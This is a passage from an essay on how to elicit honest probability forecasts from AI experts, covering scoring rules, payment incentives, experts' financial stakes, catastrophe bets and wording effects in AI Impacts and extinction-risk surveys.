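The method assumes that people treat a milestone as they would a die with the same odds. But many people dislike betting when the odds are unclear. For them, the corrected figure is the chance on a die that they find as attractive as a bet on the milestone, and this may be lower than their credence. The method also can't distinguish between beliefs that lead to the same report. If an expert says 50% whenever her credence is anywhere from 40% to 60%, no correction curve can recover her actual credence.

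### Showing people the incentives

Researchers usually can't check whether a report is honest, because they don't know what the person believes. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, avoided this problem by giving students a probability and asking them to report it back. In each of ten rounds, a student learned the chance that a hidden urn was the red one (20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%) and then stated how likely it was to be red. The binarized rule determined the student's chance of winning $8.

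All the students read that reporting their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. The other information they received about the payment differed between groups of about 60 students.

| What students learned about the payment | Wrong reports, all rounds | Wrong reports when the chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Only that accurate reports were best | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| Also how the prize draw worked, without figures | 24.5% | 27.8% |
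| Also the chance of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |

Showing students the figures roughly doubled the share of wrong reports. Most of the extra errors were towards 50%. When the chance was not 50%, students shifted their reports towards 50% in 28.3% of cases if they saw the figures and 5.8% if they read only that accuracy was best. Another group started without the figures but saw their own chances of winning after each round. Their share of wrong reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

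The figures make hedging look attractive. A student who knows the chance of red is 80% but reports 70% lowers the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, and raises it from 36% to 51% if it is blue. The 15-point gain is easier to notice than its one-in-five probability, and the overall chance of winning falls from 84% to 83%. Several students wrote that they had stayed near 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of winning, and one thought this would earn the most money. Students who were more risk-averse in a separate task were no more likely to misreport, so the misreporting doesn't seem to come from risk aversion, the problem the binarized rule was designed to solve.

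The students also had to revise their answers after seeing balls drawn from the urn, and the effect was smaller when they had to form a probability this way rather than copy one down. With the figures on screen, 33% of answers were more than 15 points from the correct one, compared with 25–28% in most of the other conditions.

The bias can still change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment in which students add up numbers and then judge how likely they are to have come first in a group of four. Without the figures, men rated their chance of coming first 15 points higher than similarly performing women did, much as in the original study. With the figures, the gap was 4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. A survey comparing economists with computer scientists could similarly miss a real difference if one group's beliefs were further from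 the middle.

Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull towards the middle. That rules out some mistakes in the analysis but can't show whether other participants would behave the same way. Experiments with other payment rules give better evidence on that. Danz and colleagues found a similar problem with an ordinary Brier-type payment. When the chance was not 50%, showing participants the payment figures raised wrong reports from 25.6% to 39.2%. Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, found that explaining a matching mechanism like Karni's also increased false reports, because participants misunderstood it. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, review the experimental tests and conclude that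 the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest answers.

None of this shows that rewarding accuracy is harmful. The students who did best could also win $8 for accurate answers and had read that honesty was the way to win it, but they hadn't seen the numbers that tempted others to hedge.

### Paid and unpaid answers

Comparing paid answers with unpaid ones tests the incentives more directly. Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015), in *Belief elicitation*, asked people in a simple two-player game what they expected the other player to do. Some stated their beliefs without payment, and others answered under one of five payment methods designed to reward honesty. The unpaid answers were just as accurate, and the probabilities people gave for an event and its opposite came just as close to adding up to 100%. But the paid answers better predicted people's own later choices in the game.

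This last result is probably the best laboratory evidence for incentives, because it concerns validity. If people act on their beliefs, a report that predicts their actions is more likely to match those beliefs, even if it is no more accurate about the world. Payment may also have made people think harder about the game and form beliefs they would not otherwise have had.

More of the recent evidence favours unpaid questions. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, compared the binarized rule and a matching mechanism with simply asking. Both paid methods took participants more time and effort. The binarized rule produced systematically larger errors than asking, while the matching mechanism reduced accuracy by less. Participants who were good at reasoning about probabilities made smaller errors under the matching mechanism. This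 skill didn't help them with the binarized rule, which is a reason not to assume that AI experts would cope with that rule better than the average online participant.

Payment doesn't always make people try harder, either. In a second experiment, Sonnemans and Offerman asked people to estimate how much of a wheel of fortune was blue. Participants could request up to 20 slow practice spins of each wheel before answering. Those on a flat fee put in about as much effort as those on a Brier-type payment, and their estimates were about as good. But Danz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which paid answers did better than unpaid ones.

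### Prizes for the top forecasters

Prizes for the top scorers can reward exaggeration even if the scoring rule is proper. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and another believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens. By her own estimate, this raises her chance of winning to 80%, even though it also raises her expected Brier penalty from 0.16 to 0.1825.

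With more contestants, exaggerating can pay even for someone who agrees with everyone else. Suppose 100 experts each give ten independent milestones a 70% chance. If they all report honestly, they tie, and each has a 1% chance of winning a random draw for the prize. Now suppose one of them says 100% for every milestone. Her total penalty is 1 for each milestone that fails to arrive. If k fail, everyone else's total penalty is

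0.09 × (10 − k) + 0.49 × k = 0.9 + 0.4k

She has the lowest penalty if at most one milestone fails, which happens with probability 0.7¹⁰ + 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹, or about 15%. She has raised her expected penalty from 2.1 to 3 but made herself 15 times as likely to win.

Some contestants do think this way. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to forecast American college basketball games, later described modelling both the games and the other contestants' submissions, then looking for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

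Exaggeration does not always make combined forecasts less accurate. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model by Kenneth Lichtendahl and others in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. But Witkowski and colleagues also note that more sophisticated ways of combining forecasts usually beat simple averages and can use honest reports. If the goal is to learn what the experts believe, exaggeration is still an error.

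Changing the scoring rule doesn't solve the problem. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best policy if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. There are infinitely many possible reports but only finitely many combinations of outcomes and winners, so some dishonest report always does as well as an honest one.

Their solution is to choose the winner by a weighted lottery. Each forecaster's chance depends on how her score compares with the average score of the others. For a single event and n forecasters, with a score of 1 minus the Brier penalty, her chance can be

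(1/n) × (1 + her score − the average of the others' scores)

These chances add up to 1. She can't affect the other forecasters' scores, so she maximizes her chance of winning by maximizing her own expected score, which she does by reporting her credence. Here too, this holds even if she is risk-averse. In the two-forecaster example, an honest report of 80% gives her a 50.5% chance of winning, and a report of 95% gives her 49.4%.

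The formula gives no one more than twice the average chance of winning, so luck mostly decides a contest with many forecasters. With LEAP's 339 experts and a hypothetical $10,000 prize, an expert who misreported a probability by ten points on one question would lose about 30 cents on average, the same as if the institute divided the $10,000 into 339 separate Brier payments. The lottery keeps the excitement of a large prize and removes the incentive to exaggerate, but it doesn't give experts a stronger incentive to be honest than the separate payments would.

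A second version holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most of them. As the number of events grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. But this version guarantees honesty only if learning how one event turned out wouldn't change a forecaster's beliefs about the others. AI milestones don't fit this condition well, because if AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem early, most experts would presumably raise their forecasts for other mathematical milestones too.

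Murphy and colleagues concede in their footnote that LEAP's accuracy prizes may have the defect that these lotteries fix. How much this matters depends on the number of prizes, how steeply they rise towards the top and how much the experts care about winning. An expert who answers for the flat fee and ignores the prizes has no reason to exaggerate.

### Whether to pay experts for accuracy

The experiments give fairly good reason to pay a flat fee and ask a plain question when experts have no motive to mislead. People who agree to take part seem to try reasonably hard without a bonus, and complicated payments introduce errors of their own. If a survey rewards accuracy, it should tell experts that honest answers serve them best and describe the rule briefly, without a table of payoffs. This may work less well with computer scientists, who can calculate the payoffs themselves.

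The case is weaker for experts who want to look bold or protect an employer, because students guessing the colour of an urn have no such motives. Incentives could help here, since an unpaid survey gives these experts no financial reason to report what they believe. But the payments would have to be large enough to outweigh their other motives. The engineer would expect to lose $25 by saying 90%, which might deter someone with only a mild wish to sound optimistic, but probably not the engineer.

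A panel like LEAP could test this by randomly assigning half its experts to a flat fee and half to payments based on their own scores. If the experts paid by score gave answers closer to 50%, they could have been posturing less or hedging more. Adding a few questions with known probabilities, such as the roll of a die, would help to tell these apart, because experts have no reason to posture about them.

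## Experts whose fortunes depend on the event they forecast

An AI milestone might make an expert rich or put her out of work, so a dollar she wins may matter much more to her if the milestone happens than if it doesn't, or the reverse. When the value of money to a person depends on whether the forecast event happens, she has *outcome-dependent utility*, which economists usually call state-dependent utility.

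The effect on small bets is easy to work out. Let a be the value to her of an extra dollar if the milestone arrives, and b its value if the milestone doesn't arrive. If her credence is p and she buys a $1 ticket on the milestone for x dollars, she gains a(1 − x) with probability p and loses bx with probability 1 − p. She is indifferent when the two balance, which gives

x ÷ (1 − x) = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × (a ÷ b)

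The odds implied by her price are therefore her true odds multiplied by the ratio of the two values. Small Brier payments lead to the same result. For each dollar at stake, she chooses the report q that maximizes

pa[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)b[1 − q²]

and the best q satisfies the same equation as x. If her credence is 20%, her odds are 1 to 4. If a dollar is worth a quarter as much to her when the milestone arrives, she reports odds of 1 to 16, or about 6%.

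| Credence | Dollar worth ¼ as much if the event happens | ½ as much | Twice as much | 4 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 11% | 33% | 50% |
| 60% | 27% | 43% | 75% | 86% |
| 90% | 69% | 82% | 95% | 97% |

If a dollar is worth nothing after the event, as with human extinction, the best report is zero whatever she believes.

Paying an expert in chances of a prize doesn't correct for her stake in the milestone, and neither does matching the milestone against a lottery, because both methods assume that the prize is worth the same to her whether or not the milestone is reached. If her credence is 20% and the prize is worth a quarter as much to her if the milestone is reached, she is indifferent between a ticket that pays if it is reached and a lottery ticket with about a 6% chance of paying.

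### What her choices reveal

A researcher who knew the ratio could divide it out, so we might hope to learn the ratio from the expert's other choices. Baccelli (2015) examines this possibility in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* with a well-known example. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. Smith is a surgeon, and his wife wants his professional opinion of her chances before she decides. She asks a decision theorist to infer that opinion from his bets.

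If her death would make Smith more cautious with money, an experimenter can easily detect that something is wrong with his bets by varying the prize. Baccelli supposes that x dollars are worth x to Smith if she lives and √x if she dies, and that he gives each outcome 50%. Smith can bet either on an event that has a 10% chance and requires the operation to succeed, or on the operation failing. With a $100 prize, the first bet is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him and the second 0.5 × 10 = 5, so he takes the first. With a $9 prize, the first is worth 0.9 and the second 1.5, so he switches. His ranking of the two events should not depend on the size of the prize.

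But if her death would halve his enjoyment of every dollar, he never switches. At every stake, he bets exactly like a man with ordinary desires who thinks the operation has a one-in-three chance of failing. If nothing would matter to him after her death, he bets like someone certain that she will live. Baccelli concludes that, in general, we can safely infer only that a person who cares about a bet on an event gives that event some chance.

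For the same reason, a cleverer payment rule wouldn't help. An expert's choices depend only on the products pa and (1 − p)b. Suppose a second expert has a different credence p′, also between 0 and 1, and values a dollar at a × p/p′ if the milestone arrives and b × (1 − p)/(1 − p′) if it doesn't. Both products are unchanged, so the two experts rank all payments in the same order. They will therefore give the same answer to any bet, scoring rule or lottery whose payments depend only on what the expert says and what happens. Tsakas (2023) gives a general version of this argument in *Belief identification by proxy*. Edi Karni and Zvi Safra published the consequence for experimenters in *The impossibility of experimental elicitation of subjective probabilities* (1995).

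The result means that payments alone can't guarantee honesty unless the researcher already knows how the expert's stakes affect the value of money to her. Because the result is about incentives, it leaves open whether she has a credence and whether she would state it honestly if simply asked.

Leonard Savage's theory of choice assumes that this problem doesn't arise, but he admitted in a letter that it was serious and said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". Some theorists have not considered it a problem, because each of the rival credences predicts the person's choices equally well. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, replies that this misses why people consult experts. An investor who asks a property expert about future house prices wants to know what the expert believes, not whether the expert will buy a house. Similarly,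 a policymaker reads a survey of AI researchers to learn what they believe.

### Adding other evidence

Researchers have found ways around the impossibility result, all of which add something to ordinary bets. In one, a researcher asks the expert to imagine that a fair coin will decide whether the milestone arrives, and to say what she would then pay for a ticket that pays $1 if it does. If she says 20 cents, a dollar must be worth a quarter as much to her if the milestone arrives as if it doesn't. Her real price of 6 cents for the same ticket then implies a credence of about 20%. Karni and David Schmeidler developed methods of this kind, and in 1990 Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proposed a related method in which people compare lotteries across different outcomes.

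Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to go beyond actual choices, as this one does. But doing so weakens the case for betting, because if we trust what the expert says about an imaginary coin, we could almost as well trust her when she states her credence.

Another approach is to pay so much that the expert's other stakes no longer matter. Karni's *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent* (1999) and Jaffray and Karni's *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable* (1999) both propose versions that assume a limit to how much satisfaction money can bring. As Tsakas points out, the estimate approaches the true credence only as the payments become enormous, so the researcher needs either a huge budget or, again, imaginary money. Jaffray and Karni's second procedure first infers from a person's choices how much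 she stands to gain or lose from the event, and then corrects for it. This could work for a shareholder, but not for someone who cares about the event for its own sake.

Tsakas's own solution is to ask about a second event, a *proxy*, in which the expert has no further stake once she knows whether the milestone arrived. Suppose an engineer with a 40% credence reads a prediction that the milestone will arrive. The researcher tells her that there is a 50% chance that it came from a well-informed forecaster and a 50% chance that a computer generated it at random. If she knew it was random she would stay at 40%, and if she knew it was informed she would move to 80%. The researcher then asks two scored questions:

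- If the milestone arrives, how likely is it that the prediction was random? (She should say 33%.)
- If it doesn't arrive, how likely is it that the prediction was random? (She should say 75%.)

Each question pays out in only one of the two futures, so it doesn't matter that she values money differently in the other. She thinks there is a 50% chance overall that the prediction was random. If y is the probability she gives the milestone after reading the prediction, then 0.33y + 0.75(1 − y) = 0.5, so y is 60%. The probability she gives the milestone if the prediction was random is therefore 0.33 × 0.6 ÷ 0.5, or 40%, which is what she believed at the start.

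This method is ingenious, but it requires the engineer to reason precisely about probabilities. If she answers 40% to the first question instead of 33%, the same calculation gives a credence of 57%. The method also doesn't work for extinction, because no payment after extinction could motivate her to answer the first question carefully.

### Shareholders and people whose jobs are exposed

An expert with a financial stake in an event will be richer if it turns out one way than the other, so an extra dollar can be worth a different amount to her in each case. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999) show in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* that such stakes do not distort the results if she values every dollar the same however rich she is. If she values extra dollars less as she gets richer, her stakes can distort the results of bets, scoring rules and lotteries. Kadane and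 Robert Winkler had earlier called the absence of such stakes the *no-stakes condition*.

An engineer whose shares will soar if a milestone arrives might have $4 million if it does and $1 million if it doesn't. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to her wealth, a dollar is worth a quarter as much to her if the milestone arrives as if it doesn't. With a credence of 40%, she maximizes her expected utility by reporting 14%. A translator who expects the same milestone to halve her lifetime wealth values an extra dollar twice as much if it arrives, so the same credence leads her to report 57%. Both use the scoring rule as insurance, since it pays them more in the future where they are poorer.

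So a scored survey may make shareholders look more sceptical than they are, and workers who fear for their jobs look more convinced. But the engineer may also hope that a bullish forecast will raise the share price, which gives her a reason to report a higher probability. We can't tell from her shareholding alone whether her report is too high or too low.

Some experimental evidence supports the insurance effect. Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, asked people for the probabilities of different results of rolling two ten-sided dice and paid them with a Brier-type rule. Participants who would also receive a bonus if the event happened reported significantly lower probabilities, as the theory predicts for people who dislike risk. But the bonus and the scoring payment came from the same experimenter in the same session. An engineer answering a survey may not connect a small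 accuracy payment with her shares, and then the distortion would be much smaller.

Armantier and Treich also let some participants place a side bet on the event. Those who bet more gave more biased reports, which suggests they were *hedging*, or using one payment to offset the risk in another. In their model, the report stays the same across a range of beliefs.

A scoring rule is equivalent to a bundle of tickets offered at different prices, each paying $1 if the event happens. Suppose an expert can freely buy and sell the same ticket on a prediction market for 60 cents. She should buy every ticket the researcher offers for less than 60 cents, since she can resell it at a profit, and decline every ticket that costs more, since the market is cheaper. She therefore reports 60%, whether she believes 20% or 90%, and can act on her real opinion in the market. Few AI markets are large enough for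 this strategy to work perfectly, but a survey that pays large rewards on a question with an active market may partly be measuring the market price.

### Experts who want to influence a decision

Some experts care more about what people do with the forecast than about the milestone itself. A researcher who wants stricter regulation has a reason to report a high probability of catastrophe, and a lobbyist for an AI company has a reason to report a low one. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) designs scoring rules for this situation.

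Suppose a regulator will require licences for large AI models if an expert gives a particular accident at least a 30% chance. The expert believes the chance is 20%, but the licences are worth $50 to her. If she receives $100 minus $100 times her Brier score, saying 30% costs her only $1 on average, so she exaggerates. Boutilier proposes subtracting from her payment whatever she gains from the decision, which here means deducting $50 if the regulator introduces licences. She then gains nothing by changing the decision, so only the proper score influences her report. Boutilier proves that every rule that makes honesty her best policy must consist of a proper score minus her benefit from the decision.

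But if the licences are worth $5,000 to her, an honest report of 40% leaves her owing about $4,924 on average, and she will refuse to take part. The regulator can compensate her by adding a fixed sum to every payment. To ensure that she takes part whatever she thinks the regulator would do without her, it may have to pay her as much as she could possibly gain from one decision over another. Boutilier advises choosing experts who have little at stake in the decision or whose interests already match the decision-maker's.

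The regulator also has to know how much each decision is worth to her. If it can estimate each value to within a range of width δ, and always uses the midpoint, she can gain at most δ by misreporting. Under a Brier payment of M dollars, a misreport of size d costs her M × d², so she will never misreport by more than √(δ ÷ M). If δ is $50 and M is $100, she could misreport by up to 71 percentage points. Limiting the misreport to 10 points would require a payment of $5,000.

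The expert is most tempted to misreport near the 30% threshold. Small misreports there do little harm to the decision, because the regulator is almost indifferent between its options, but they do more harm to someone who wants to know what the expert believes. Keeping the threshold secret weakens the temptation but doesn't remove it.

I expect this problem to be worse for a lone witness before a legislature than for a panelist in LEAP, since one answer among hundreds hardly moves the median. But a researcher who thinks a high number could help save millions of lives may value even a small influence more than any prize.

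### Bets on catastrophe

People who expect a catastrophe can still bet on it if the other side pays them up front. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. If unaligned AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

If Yudkowsky can earn a return of r a year above inflation, and thinks the world has a probability p of ending by then, the bet is worth taking when

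100 × (1 + r)¹³ > 200 × (1 − p)

| Return above inflation | Lowest credence in catastrophe that justifies Yudkowsky's side |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

The bet is equivalent to a loan at 5.5% above inflation that Yudkowsky never has to repay if the world ends. Someone with high-interest credit card debt would accept these terms without expecting a catastrophe. For Caplan, the same figures are upper limits, so if he could safely earn 2% elsewhere, the bet is consistent with any credence in catastrophe below 35%. The bet also requires Caplan to trust Yudkowsky to pay, and Yudkowsky to have a good use for an extra $100 before the world ends.

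Shorter bets are more informative about beliefs because investment returns matter less. In 2024 Vasco Grilo, who writes about effective altruism, paid the AI safety campaigner Greg Colbourn €10,000. Colbourn agreed to pay back €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not killed everyone by the end of 2027. Earning 4% a year after inflation for about three and a half years would lower the probability of extinction at which Colbourn breaks even only from 50% to 43%. His side of the bet is therefore harder to explain as a cheap loan, although it could still be a way to fund or publicize a cause.

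A researcher could build a scoring rule on the same principle by paying the expert now what she would earn if the catastrophe happened, and paying the rest later if it doesn't. If she reported 10% under a $100 Brier payment, she would get $19 now and another $80 if the world survives. The later payment must include interest, because otherwise an expert who prefers money sooner would gain by overstating the risk. Without interest, an expert who believes 10% would do best to report 48%, given a 14-year wait and a discount rate of 4%.

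### Interest rates as a forecast

In a 2023 essay, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that the bond market already offers a bet of this kind. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save, and people who expect to be much richer soon would rather borrow. Both push interest rates up. In a standard economic model, the interest rate above inflation is roughly

impatience + yearly chance of extinction + (how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer × growth)

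With impatience of 1%, growth of 2% and a multiplier of 1, the rate is 3%. A 3% yearly chance of extinction would raise it to 6%, and growth of 30% a year would raise it to 31%. Long-term US interest rates, adjusted for inflation, were below 2% at the time, so Chow and colleagues concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI, whether good or bad, in the next few decades.

Critics reply that few investors could profit by correcting the market. Someone who expects extinction can bet against long-term bonds, but profits only if other investors come to agree before it happens. Borrowing to spend more now avoids this problem, but most people can't borrow enough to move a global market. The argument also depends on who gets rich, because workers who expect AI to take their jobs have a reason to save more, which pushes interest rates down.

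In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at American bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields tended to fall and stay lower for weeks. Investors may have come to expect less growth, or to think that extinction and extreme abundance were both less likely. A yield depends on both how likely investors think each future is and how much a dollar would be worth to them in it, so it has the same ambiguity as the engineer's report. It also reflects the views of investors in general, few of whom are AI experts.

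### Waiting for the payout

Even an expert with no stake in a milestone may offer less for a ticket than her probability suggests if the ticket takes years to pay. If she can earn 4% a year elsewhere, a guaranteed dollar in 14 years is worth about 58 cents to her today. A ticket that she thinks has a 60% chance of paying that dollar is worth 0.6 × 58, or about 35 cents. Someone who reads that price as her probability will be 25 points too low. Dividing the price by 58 cents recovers the 60%, provided we know what return she could get elsewhere.

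Prediction markets make this harder because a "yes" ticket and a "no" ticket together usually cost $1, although the pair is worth only 58 cents today if the payout is 14 years away. When each costs 50 cents, buying one and holding it makes sense only for someone who thinks the event is more than 87% or less than 13% likely. Unlikely events can also remain overpriced. If "yes" costs 5 cents, betting against it means paying 95 cents for a "no" ticket worth at most 58 cents today, so even someone certain that the event won't happen has no reason to buy one and hold it.

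Scored surveys avoid most of this if they pay on the same date whatever happens, because the delay then makes every payment less valuable without favouring either answer. But if a survey pays as soon as the milestone arrives and otherwise waits for the deadline, a payment for "yes" is worth more than an equal payment for "no". If "yes" would pay ten years earlier, its dollar is worth 1.48 times as much at 4% annual interest. An expert who believes the milestone has a 60% chance would then do best to report 69%.

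Platforms can reduce the cost of waiting by paying interest on stakes. Kalshi, an American prediction market, began doing this in 2024 for open positions as well as idle cash, initially at about 4% a year. Polymarket began paying 4% a year in 2025, but only on positions in selected long-running markets. These payments remove the cost of waiting only for traders who couldn't earn more elsewhere. Someone who expects AI to make technology shares soar would still give up expected gains by locking up money at 4%, so long-dated AI markets may still deter some of the people most confident that the milestones will arrive.

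## Whether rewording the question changes the number

Researchers can test a reported probability without paying anyone, by asking for the same belief in different ways. If a procedure measures one credence, equivalent questions should get equivalent answers. For example, if the economist's credence that a milestone will arrive by 2040 is 50%, she should say 50% when asked for the probability, 2040 when asked for the year by which arrival is as likely as not, and "1 in 2" when asked for a chance of the form "1 in X".

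Small differences don't matter much, since people round their answers and get tired. A large difference could have several causes. The economist may have taken the two versions to describe different events, in which case she may have reported two credences correctly. She may have a settled belief but find it hard to express in one of the formats. Or she may have no settled belief and make up an answer to whichever question she gets. Better wording can fix the first problem and a better format may fix the second, but neither will help if she has no settled belief to report.

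Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the engineer who believes 40% and says 90% can also say "9 in 10" and name a price of 90 cents. An honest person who gets both versions in one sitting can also pass by remembering her first answer and converting it, so researchers often give each version to a different random group. Large random groups should have similar beliefs on average, so a wide gap between their answers means that many people would have answered the other version differently.

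### Every task and every occupation

The best-known example among AI experts comes from AI Impacts, a project led by Katja Grace that surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In its 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), most respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning that for every occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares the results with those of two later surveys.

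| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Year with a 50% chance of full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

In 2023, 1,714 people answered the first question and 774 answered the second.

The order of the dates is even stranger than the size of the gap. Three times, the surveys found later dates for full automation of labor than for high-level machine intelligence. If occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so full automation of labor must be possible by the time high-level machine intelligence arrives. A coherent expert would therefore give full automation at least as high a probability by any date.

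A gap in years can exaggerate a difference in belief. To get these dates, the researchers fit a curve to each expert's answers, average the curves and find the year when the average reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls. If the average curve is rising by only half a percentage point a year, a ten-point difference in probability becomes a 20-year gap. But this can't explain why the event that should come first has the later date.

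Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. They consider whether the two questions describe different events. Some of the possible differences can be checked against the surveys' other results.

One possible explanation for the gap is that only the question about tasks told experts to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". In 2023, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. If it rose steadily between those dates, it was 30% by 2037, compared with 10% for full automation by the same year. For disruption alone to explain that gap, the experts would have had to put the chance of a major disruption to science by 2037 at two thirds or more. That seems far too pessimistic for a group in which 68% thought high-level machine intelligence was more likely to turn out well than badly.

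In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) raise the further possibility that "occupations", unlike "tasks", made people think of physical work. But when the 2023 survey asked for an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could fully automate, the most common type of answer was computing and mathematical jobs. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in North America expected high-level machine intelligence in 74 years but the automation of AI research in about 124. AI research is mostly done at a desk, so robotics can't be the main reason for the later date.

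The preprint also suggests that some experts answered the question about occupations as if it asked when employers would adopt the machines, although the wording told them to think about "feasibility, not adoption". This would be a case of ambiguity and probably explains part of the gap. It could explain the whole gap only if many experts expected society to leave superior machines unused for decades. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, doubts in *AI Impacts Survey* that they expect this, since for two generations the machines would also do AI research better and more cheaply than people.

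The order of the questions may matter more. Before forecasting full automation, experts estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, so they already had a hard case in mind. Someone who reads "every task" without answering those questions first may think of typical tasks instead of the hardest one. AI Impacts could test this by asking some people about full automation without the occupation questions.

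If that is the explanation, the experts understood the words but hadn't worked out what they implied. Scott Alexander makes a similar argument in *Through a Glass Darkly*. In a 2010 poll, more Americans supported letting "gays" serve in the military than letting "homosexuals" do so. Alexander thinks respondents without a firm opinion formed one on the spot and were influenced by the wording, even though they knew both words referred to the same people. Many of the AI researchers had spent their careers on narrow technical problems and may never have considered when machines would be able to do everything.

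These dates are now mainly of historical interest, because AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 and published the results under the headline *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Earlier dates aren't necessarily more consistent with each other. Both forecasts moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, but they were still 69 years apart in 2023.

### Asking for a year or a probability

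The AI Impacts surveys contain a second test in which the event stays the same. In 2023, half of the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. The other half gave the chance that it would arrive within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Both questions ask for points on the same curve, which shows how an expert's probability rises over time.

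People who gave years put the 50% point for high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Asking for probabilities produced later dates in all three surveys. In an example Alexander gives from 2016, about classifying images, experts who gave a year put the 50% point at 2020, and those who gave a probability put it at 2026.

Both groups read the same definition, so ambiguity about the milestone can't easily explain this. Part of the explanation may be that experts can't express some beliefs in one of the formats. An expert who thinks there is a 60% chance that machines will never do every task better than people can honestly say "30% within 50 years", but has no honest answer to "in how many years will the chance be 50%?" A person with only a vague opinion may also take the form's periods of 10, 20 and 50 years as a hint about what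 the researchers consider reasonable, and spread her probabilities over them.

People may also choose a distance into the future that sounds right. Alexander calls the extreme version of this Platt's Law, after Charles Platt, who observed that forecasts of transformative AI always seem to be about 30 years away. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later. It would have moved six years if experts had kept naming the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept the same calendar date. Some of the delay could be honest revision. But if "ten years" partly means "this is hard, though not hopeless", it is a poor guide to the expert's probability for a particular year.

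Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. The resulting date of 2047 therefore depends on a choice unrelated to AI. A survey that used only one format would have reported about 2040 or about 2057, depending on the format. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year change in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, reports results for the two formats separately, which at least lets readers see how much they differ.

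The 13-year change is still informative because both surveys used both formats. Even the longer of the two 2023 estimates, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years. If the wording biases both surveys in a similar way, comparing them can show that experts' views have changed, even if neither survey measures exactly what experts believe.

Comparing random groups doesn't show how consistent any one expert is. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, describe a design that could show this. They recruited 1,147 people online for seven surveys, and each person answered the same twelve questions in the first and fifth surveys, with the formats reversed. With other surveys in between, people are less likely to remember and convert their earlier answers. A panel like LEAP could do this with AI experts, although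 some would have good reasons to change their minds between surveys. Repeating some questions in the same format would show how much of the change in answers came from experts changing their minds.

### One in fifteen million

The largest known effect of this kind involves human extinction. In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Karger and colleagues reported the results of a 2022 tournament on existential risks run by the Forecasting Research Institute. They also surveyed 912 college graduates, asking for percentages. In a follow-up survey, they asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "1 in X".

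| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million |

The first pair of answers differs by a factor of 750,000 and the second by a factor of 600,000.

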